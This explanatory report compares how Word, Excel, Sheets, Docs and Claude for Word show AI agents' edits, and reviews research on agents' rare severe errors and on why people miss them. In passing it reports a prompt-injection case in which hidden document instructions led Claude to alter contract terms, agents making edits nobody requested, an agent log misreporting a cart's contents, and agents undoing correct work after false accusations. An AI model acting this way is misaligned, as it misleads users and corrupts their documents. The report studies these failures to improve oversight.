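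The agent also keeps earlier revisions separate from its own proposals. If the mill had already marked up the bakery's contract, the manager could still see which changes came from the mill. Users can apply the agent's suggestions one at a time or all at once. Applying them all at once is quicker, but a manager who does so without reading each suggestion is again relying on the agent to have made the right changes.

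At first, the agent was available only in the United States, on Windows, through Microsoft's early-access programme. Some people who commented on the post were in the programme but couldn't find the agent. One worked out that it also needed a full Copilot licence, a particular release of Word and an administrator's permission to use Anthropic's models. The preview went worldwide in June. By October 7, when Microsoft last updated *MC1388706* (2026), the product was called Copilot for Legal and still had no date for general release. The people who can use it are therefore mostly lawyers and contract managers, who already know how to read a redline.

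### Excel's marks, temporary and lasting

In April 2026, Microsoft gave Copilot in Excel a switch between "Chat only" and "Allow editing". Editing was the default for many users. The same update added a plan mode, in which Copilot lists its steps and the data it may use, and the user can adjust the plan before Copilot changes the workbook.

Copilot highlights its changes on the grid and puts a green mark on the tab of each sheet it has modified. The marks are useful because a workbook shows only one sheet at a time. If the manager asked for a change to the price list and the sales sheet's tab also had a green mark, they would know to check that sheet.

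The marks last for one Copilot turn, meaning a request and Copilot's work on it, and then clear to avoid clutter. A colleague who opens the workbook the next day won't see them. The manager may also lose them by making a second request before checking the changes from the first.

Clearing the marks is a bigger problem when the user doesn't watch the agent make its edits. Since November 2026, Copilot on the iPhone has been able to continue a task in the cloud after the user puts the phone away, according to Releasebot's copy of Microsoft's notes. Excel notifies the user when the task is done. It is unclear from the notes whether the highlights remain when the user opens the workbook on a computer.

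Excel's lasting record of changes is the Show Changes pane. Microsoft's *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026) announced that in Excel for the web, the pane would add a small flag and a Copilot icon to any change a collaborator made with Copilot. The card already names the collaborator, so readers can see both who was responsible and that AI was involved. The flag and icon don't help with changes the pane leaves out, such as filters and hidden rows. Since August, users have also been able to ask Copilot about the pane's history.

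Between October 28 and November 3, 2026, Microsoft began including links in Copilot's replies in Excel. According to Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the links take users to new sheets, tables and ranges, and also to charts and shapes, which Show Changes doesn't cover. Previously, users had to find the edits themselves. The links cover only the changes mentioned in the reply, but if the reply leaves out a sheet that Copilot changed, the sheet's green tab should still show that it was edited.

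Excel lets users choose edits before it makes them in at least one kind of task, data cleaning. A skill that Microsoft began releasing to everyone in October finds problems such as duplicates, extra spaces and inconsistent dates. It explains each problem, and the user selects which fixes to apply. This choice is useful because two identical lines in the bakery's sales sheet could be a duplicate or two real orders from the same café.

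Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Got 3 Updates* describes a more general preview that appears before Copilot adds columns, formulas or formatting. But according to Microsoft's FAQ, Copilot's editing mode changes the workbook directly. Perhaps only some edits get a preview, or the two sources describe different versions.

Microsoft warns on the same page that once the user saves Copilot's changes, everyone with access to the workbook can see them, including people who have it open. Users can undo the changes or go back to an earlier version. Since July, Copilot has also worked in files with AutoSave turned off, so a cautious manager can let it edit, check the result, and close the workbook without saving if something is wrong.

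Microsoft's newest agent, Autopilot, started reaching early-access customers on November 17. It can work without waiting for a prompt and can contribute to documents. Each Autopilot has its own identity and a named human manager, and Microsoft's systems log its actions under its name. But Microsoft describes the log as an audit trail for security teams, so someone who opens a document that Autopilot has edited may see no more about the changes than with earlier agents.

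### Google asks about bigger and bigger edits

Gemini in Google Sheets began to change data and layout in 2025. It could sort or filter a sheet, build a pivot table or add a dropdown list. Neowin reported that Gemini first showed the proposed edit in a card, where the user could adjust its settings before clicking "Apply". The user could also undo the edit.

A card works better than highlighting for edits such as filtering. A filter changes no cells, so there is nothing to highlight, but users can read on a card that Gemini is about to show only April's orders. At that point, Gemini could work on only one table at a time, so users had little to check.

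Google (2025) announced on October 16 that Gemini could carry out several actions from one prompt. In one example, Gemini cleans up a sales report by deleting the rows of inactive sales reps, highlighting the top performers in green and adding a column for notes. The deletion is the riskiest of the three actions and the only one that leaves nothing to look at afterwards. The announcement doesn't mention whether the user could approve each action separately.

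Since April 22, 2026, Gemini has also been able to build or edit whole spreadsheets in Google Sheets. It gathers information from the web and the user's files, emails and chats, then presents a plan. Once the user approves the plan, it builds the spreadsheet, for example a profit-and-loss dashboard. Google (2026) doesn't describe any highlights or list of edited cells for checking the result.

A sound plan can still produce a wrong formula, like the one that multiplied the flour price by the weight of the whole loaf. Google reported that Gemini succeeded on 70.48% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a test that uses complex real-world spreadsheets, so it failed about three in ten. The figure is from April, and Gemini may well do better now. The manager can check the spreadsheet later in the version history, though it is unclear whether Gemini's edits would have a different colour from the manager's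 own.

The new version launched only in the United States and in English. A bakery in Europe may have kept using the older design for some time.

Google Docs got a different display on the same day. Users can ask Gemini to edit the whole document or a selected passage. Google (2026) says only that user can see the suggested edits until they approve them. Like Word's chat preview, this would keep the mill from seeing a price that the manager had rejected.

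Keeping suggestions private also means that if the bakery's accountant has access to the document, they can't warn the manager about a bad suggestion until it is already in the text. Google doesn't mention any mark that would then show the accountant which sentences came from Gemini. Ordinary suggestions in Docs, which automated tools have been able to make since September, are better for catching mistakes early because colleagues can see them too.

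### Claude for Word

Anthropic's Word add-in showed Claude's edits as tracked changes from the start, according to *Anthropic Launches 'Claude for Word' With Built-In AI Editing Tools* (Ticong, April 13, 2026). Claude also flagged problems such as broken cross-references and proposed fixes. At the time, the add-in was a test version for companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

Claude for Word is now generally available, including to individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's current documentation describes a tracked changes mode that the user turns on. In this mode, every edit appears as a revision in Word's own review pane. The manager should check that the mode is on before Claude edits the contract.

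Claude can also work through comments. It edits the passage each comment refers to and replies with a note on what it did. Anyone who opens the file can then read the explanation next to the edit. A colleague who had asked for a shorter notice period could see the reply without access to the manager's chat.

Explanations in the chat are easier to lose than tracked changes and comments, which are part of the Word file. Claude's add-in stores the chat history in the browser on the user's computer and doesn't copy it to other devices. Anthropic reports that some Windows users lost their chat history after updates to Microsoft 365 in September and October 2026.

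Anthropic warns that a document from outside can contain hidden instructions, even in its comments or tracked changes. In tests, such instructions could get Claude to alter contract terms or financial figures. The add-in asks for confirmation before risky operations, and Anthropic tells users to open only documents they trust and to review every tracked change before accepting it. It also advises against sending Claude's work to the other side of a deal without human review. The bakery's manager would most want help with a contract that has just come back from the mill, but that is also when the bakery would have to be especially careful.

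A single conversation with Claude can span Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but Word's tracked changes don't carry over to the other apps. In Excel, changes made through an add-in may appear in Show Changes without their previous values. PowerPoint can't track changes as they are made, as Word does, but it can compare two versions of a presentation. If a manager asks Claude to update a price in a contract, a workbook and a sales presentation, the contract may be the only file with a clear record of the change.

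### The products side by side

In this table, "not described" means the company's announcements and help pages cited above don't mention the feature. The product may still have it.

| Product | When the user approves | What the user sees | How long the marks last | Does it show that AI made the edit? | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side panels, 2024 | Before, by inserting the text | A passage in the panel | No marks | No | Ordinary undo |
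| Copilot in Word | After; before in some shared documents | Changed words, if tracking is on | Until someone accepts or rejects the tracked changes | Not described | Undo or an earlier version |
| Copilot for Legal (preview) | One suggestion at a time, or all at once | Tracked edits, with optional comments | As above | Not described | Reject the change |
| Copilot in Excel | After; before in plan mode and data cleaning | Highlighted cells, green tabs and links | One turn on the grid; up to 365 days in Show Changes | Yes, in Show Changes | Undo or an earlier version |
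| Gemini in Docs | Before | Suggested edits that only the user can see | Until approval | Not described | Not described |
| Gemini in Sheets | Before | A card for one action (2025) or a plan for the whole task (2026) | Not described | Not described | An undo option (2025) |
| Claude for Word | After, by accepting or rejecting | Deleted and inserted text | Until someone accepts or rejects the tracked changes | Not described | Undo or reject |

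Anthropic and Microsoft have both settled on Word's tracked changes for showing their agents' edits to Word files. These marks are part of the file format, so a recipient can read a revision by Claude or Copilot without having either. Spreadsheets have no comparable standard, and the marks either disappear after one turn of the conversation or are kept in an incomplete log.

Microsoft has moved from asking users before an edit to reporting it afterwards, and has made direct editing the default in Word and for many users of Excel. Google still asks first, so the table doesn't show a shift across the whole industry. In Sheets, however, Google now asks users to approve a plan for an entire spreadsheet, where it used to ask about one action. Users can approve a plan faster than a long series of cards, but they have more to check in the result.

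Office products have changed least in how they attribute edits. Only Excel clearly shows ordinary colleagues that AI took part in an edit. A tracked change in Word can include an author's name, so Microsoft and Anthropic could put the agent's name beside the user's there too.

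## How much detail lets an ordinary user spot an unwanted change?

Office products now show an agent's changes in anything from a one-line recap to a mark on every altered word. The level of detail that helps the manager most depends on the mistakes agents make. In tests of document editing, agents mostly do good work and occasionally make a bad mistake. Such mistakes are harder to catch than constant small slips, which would be visible in almost any part of the work the manager glanced at.

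### What goes wrong in long editing jobs

The largest of these tests is DELEGATE-52, from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). It uses reversible edits to measure damage to documents, which avoids having experts write a correct answer for every task. In one example, a model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back into one file in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original accounts, so any difference from them is damage.

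The researchers chained ten of these round trips, so each document was edited 20 times. The documents came from 52 fields, including accounting, cookery and crystallography. Software scored the damage by comparing content, not just characters. For example, it treated 0.2 kg of butter in a recipe as equal to 200 g, but took off many points if 200 g became 800 g.

After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models had lost about 25 points out of 100 on average.

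| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure in the first 2 edits | Runs with a severe failure in 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

A severe failure is a drop of 10 points or more in a single round trip. These drops caused about 80% of the damage, and in many other rounds the document came back almost perfect. The stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but their severe failures were fewer and came later.

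Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it in place. Alterations are harder to spot. If an agent drops three of the bakery's 40 largest customers from a list, the user can find out by counting. If it swaps two customers' prices, neither the number of customers nor the total of the prices changes.

### Replies and later results

DELEGATE-52 doesn't show how often an agent would damage the bakery's contract. Many of its edits reorganised a whole document, which caused more errors than local changes to the text. Nobody checked the work between steps, and all three models in the table now have successors. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, explains that the benchmark was designed as a stress test, not a measure of what happens to users. It adds that commercial products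 can reduce the damage by checking their own work.

Programmers also questioned the finding that tools didn't help the models. GPT-5.4's final score was 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the user simonw objected that a model using tools to read and write files still has to copy out the whole document. This is only partly right, because the models could also run code. GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits using only code and 49% using only file writing. Still, an agent with a good tool for replacing a single phrase would probably do less damage.

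Newer agents make fewer of these mistakes on short tasks, but they still make some. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) gave 170 office tasks to three agents, including OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Sol. On the 50 easiest tasks, Codex made every requested change, but in eight of them it also made a hidden sheet visible without being asked.

In a harder task, another agent, WorkBuddy, had to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It entered the new deadline but left out the condition that the invoice be compliant. A manager who checked only for "30 days" would have approved the edit. None of the three agents fully passed any of the 50 hardest tasks. But the automatic checks were strict and no independent reviewers had judged the results, so some acceptable work may have failed.

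Side effects also occur when an agent has to change only one thing. In *WordInferBench*, six agents each reformatted a single object in a Word file, such as a heading or a table. Depending on the agent, they left the rest of the document untouched in 56% to 91% of tasks. In some of the other tasks, they altered text or applied the new formatting to other objects.

### Why people miss a rare but serious change

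People often fail to notice that part of a scene has changed, which psychologists call change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed people two versions of a photograph in rapid alternation, separated by a brief blank screen. People took about eleven seconds on average to find a change in a minor part of the picture. Without the blank, they took about one second, because the change drew their attention.

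A manager who closes the old contract before opening the new one has to compare what is on the screen with a memory. People comparing two photographs separated by a short blank have the same problem, though contracts differ from photographs and the manager's gap is much longer. Showing the old and new wording side by side removes this problem, but the manager still has to recognise that the new wording is wrong.

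An unwanted change is harder to spot when nearly everything else is right. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to people's readiness to answer "nothing there" (*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, 2007). Participants could still tell the objects apart, but they had come to expect no target. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped.

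People also check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually told them when to respond. When it failed to do so, they responded to only 59% of events, compared with 97% for students without the computer.

Rare but severe errors combine these problems. Suppose one in seven of the agent's tasks contains an unwanted change, which is about how often GPT-5.4 had a severe failure in its first round trip. If each task involves 40 changes, the manager reads 280 lines for every unwanted change. The first few tasks will probably be fine, and the manager will reasonably conclude that the agent is reliable. By the time an unwanted change appears, the manager may be reading quickly or not at all.

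### What users notice when they work with agents

Beginners can fail to notice even that an agent has stopped working. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use OpenAI's Operator and Manus to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. All of them were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. When Operator froze without an error message, many users didn't realise that anything had gone wrong.

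Some people wanted to see only the finished result, while others wanted progress updates so they could supervise the agent. People in both groups found the logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as trivial ones. A log can therefore contain the right information and still not help. The study included no planted unwanted edits, so it doesn't show which kind of log would have revealed one.

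*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing different levels of detail. It describes three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 people. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised the agent using its ordinary display, which lists every step along with summaries and screenshots. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

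Another participant asked for a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the shopping cart contained only two. More detail in the log wouldn't have helped, because the log was wrong.

In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent had answered a question correctly. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary called "Specification". When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

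The researchers then built a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The table compares it with the earlier display, with differences given in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary from person to person.

| Measure | Difference with the new display |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | 0.65 less |
| Accuracy | 0.18 more, which the researchers don't consider meaningful |
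| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 more |

People worked faster, but they were hardly more accurate and felt surer of the agent when it was wrong. The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a real gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a display by whether users say it makes them confident.

Showing each edit separately doesn't guarantee that people read it either. Users of *TreeWriter* said the highlighted changes made versions easier to compare, but many accepted the AI's suggestions without looking closely, even though they had to confirm each one. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most programmers said they never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They generally gave it small tasks and checked the result.

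Careful checking also takes a long time. In Laban and colleagues' InkSync study of emails with planted errors, people took an average of 44 seconds to check one suggestion with a web search. They received about six suggestions per email and checked about two. At 44 seconds each, checking 40 changes would take about 29 minutes.

### Forty changes, one of them unwanted

Suppose the manager asks the agent to update the bakery's delivery terms for 2027 with new prices, new dates and a new address, and to replace "the Buyer" with "the Customer". The agent makes 40 changes to the 3,000-word document.

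| Kind of change | Number | In the request? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Buyer", now "the Customer" | 22 | Yes |
| Prices | 8 | Yes |
| Dates | 4 | Yes |
| Address | 3 | Yes |
| Spelling | 2 | No |
| Complaints within 24 hours of delivery, now within 72 hours | 1 | No |

The last change is the unwanted one. It would allow a café to complain on Thursday that Monday's bread is stale.

The software could show all this at several levels of detail. The table assumes that the manager reads 200 words a minute and that it takes 10 words to describe a group of changes and 12 to describe a single change, including the old and new wording.

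| Display | Words to read | Time | Where the complaint period appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence about the whole task | 20 | 6 seconds | Probably nowhere |
| Six groups | 60 | 18 seconds | On a line of its own |
| List of 40 changes | 480 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | Among 39 acceptable changes |
| Full document with changed words marked | 3,000 | 15 minutes | In its clause |
| Layers: three unrequested changes, then four groups | 76 | 23 seconds | In the first three lines |

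The sentence is the quickest to read, but the manager has to trust the agent to mention the problem. The full document is best for judging what a change means, because it shows the rest of the clause. The manager can get through it in much less than 15 minutes by jumping from mark to mark, but then it works much like the list.

Sorting the changes into six groups works here only because the unwanted change is the only one of its kind. If the agent had left the complaint period alone but raised the price of one loaf by 20 cents instead of 10, the group display would show "8 prices updated", which is true but wouldn't help the user spot the error.

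The layered display has the same weakness, but the manager can open the price group and read its eight lines in another 29 seconds. Software could open that group automatically, since prices, unlike 22 identical replacements, are worth reading individually. The manager would then need about 52 seconds in total, roughly a third of the time for the full list.

Layers also make unwanted changes a larger share of the lines the manager reads first. If one task in seven goes wrong and every task includes two harmless spelling corrections, the top layer shows 15 lines over seven tasks, and one of them is unwanted. In the full lists, only one line in 280 is. If Wolfe's results apply to lists of edits, the manager should be less likely to miss the unwanted line. That seems plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

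The same layers would work for a spreadsheet, with cells as the smallest unit and the recalculated ones at the bottom.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown ordinary users the same unwanted change at several levels of detail and counted how many noticed it. Comparing separate studies can't isolate the effect of detail. In the InkSync study, people kept out 23.4% of inaccurate edits unaided, whereas people inspecting finished spreadsheets find about 60% of errors. The tasks, errors and time limits were all different, so these figures don't show that spreadsheets are easier to check. The two agents in the PISTA study differed in more than their level of detail, so that study can't isolate its effect either.

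A proper test also has to count false alarms, meaning acceptable changes that people reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. The InkSync results include how many inaccurate edits people kept out, but not how many accurate ones they rejected.

Psychologists separate the ability to tell good from bad from the mere readiness to object with a measure called d-prime:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

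where $H$ is the share of unwanted changes people reject, $F$ is the share of acceptable changes they reject, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

| Display | Unwanted changes rejected | Acceptable changes rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| B | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |

In this invented example, people catch more errors with display B only because they object more often. They are slightly worse at telling errors from acceptable changes, and with 39 acceptable changes they would raise about eight false alarms instead of four.

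False alarms can do damage if the user asks the agent to fix the supposed mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined what agents do when someone wrongly accuses them of an error. In one task, a colleague claimed a scan had found a problem in a report. The records showed that the security team had approved the report and that it contained no secrets, but two agents removed it anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol undid correct work and accepted the blame in 35% of its runs. MiniMax-M2.7 undid correct work in 8% of its runs without admitting a mistake. A manager who doubts a change is therefore better off checking it against the saved copy than telling the agent it's wrong.

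Researchers could compare levels of detail by giving people without technical training the bakery's request and a set of edited documents. Each person would use one display: the sentence, the groups, the list, the marked document or the layers. All the displays would describe the same edits, so only the level of detail would differ.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked programmers' eyes as they worked with agents on tasks with no defect, an obvious defect or a silent one. The study also distinguishes how well people think they supervised the agent from whether they resolved the defect. The bakery test could follow this design, with a misspelled heading as the obvious defect and the changed complaint period as the silent one. Eye tracking would show whether people who missed the new period had read that line or skipped it.

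Most documents in the test should contain no unwanted change, because people who expect one in every document will read too carefully. Each person might review ten documents, with a single unwanted change somewhere in the last five. The researchers would record hits, false alarms, time and confidence, and wouldn't tell people how many unwanted changes to expect.

The test would need far more than 12 people. Suppose people catch half the unwanted changes with one display and 65% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one bad change per person, the number of people for each display is about

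$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.65\times0.35)}{(0.65-0.50)^2}\approx 166.$$

Testing five displays would take about 830 people. That is expensive for a university but probably not for a company that already has millions of users.

### Does highlighting some changes hide the rest?

The obvious objection to layers is that people will read only the top one. Research on breast X-rays supports this worry. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marked suspicious areas on the images. Among cancers the software failed to mark, X-ray readers who used it recognised 21%, while those without it recognised 46%.

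Highlighting can still be worthwhile if it picks out enough of the right changes. Let $q$ be the share of unwanted changes that the software highlights, $f$ the chance that the user catches a highlighted one, $u$ the chance of catching one that the software left unhighlighted, and $b$ the chance of catching one in a plain list. Highlighting helps if

$$qf+(1-q)u>b, \quad\text{so}\quad q>\frac{b-u}{f-u}.$$

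No one has measured these chances for documents, so this estimate uses the X-ray figures for $u$ and $b$. If the manager catches 80% of highlighted unwanted changes, the software has to highlight at least 42% of all unwanted changes to do more good than harm. If the manager catches only 60%, it has to highlight 64%. In both cases, a filter that highlights only a quarter of the unwanted changes would leave the manager worse off than a plain list would.

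The user's own request may be a better basis for sorting changes than a model's guess about what matters. The manager has already said what should change, so the software can put every other change at the top, including any to complaint periods, without having to judge its importance. The web-browsing experiments give this idea some support, since people found the most errors when they used the Specification summary. But in the final study, the gain was in speed rather than accuracy.

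The filter has to match both the new value and the clause being changed against the request. If it only looked for "45 days" in the request for the supply contract, it would treat the mistaken notice period as authorised, along with the payment period. When it can't determine which clause the manager meant, it should leave the change in the top layer.

A vague request is little help in picking out unwanted changes, as with customer records. Even a precise request may not cover everything the user wants by the time the agent finishes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked.

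The manager should therefore be able to adjust the filter while reading. After seeing the two spelling corrections, the manager could click "Spelling corrections are fine", and the software would move them to a group further down, leaving only the new complaint period at the top.
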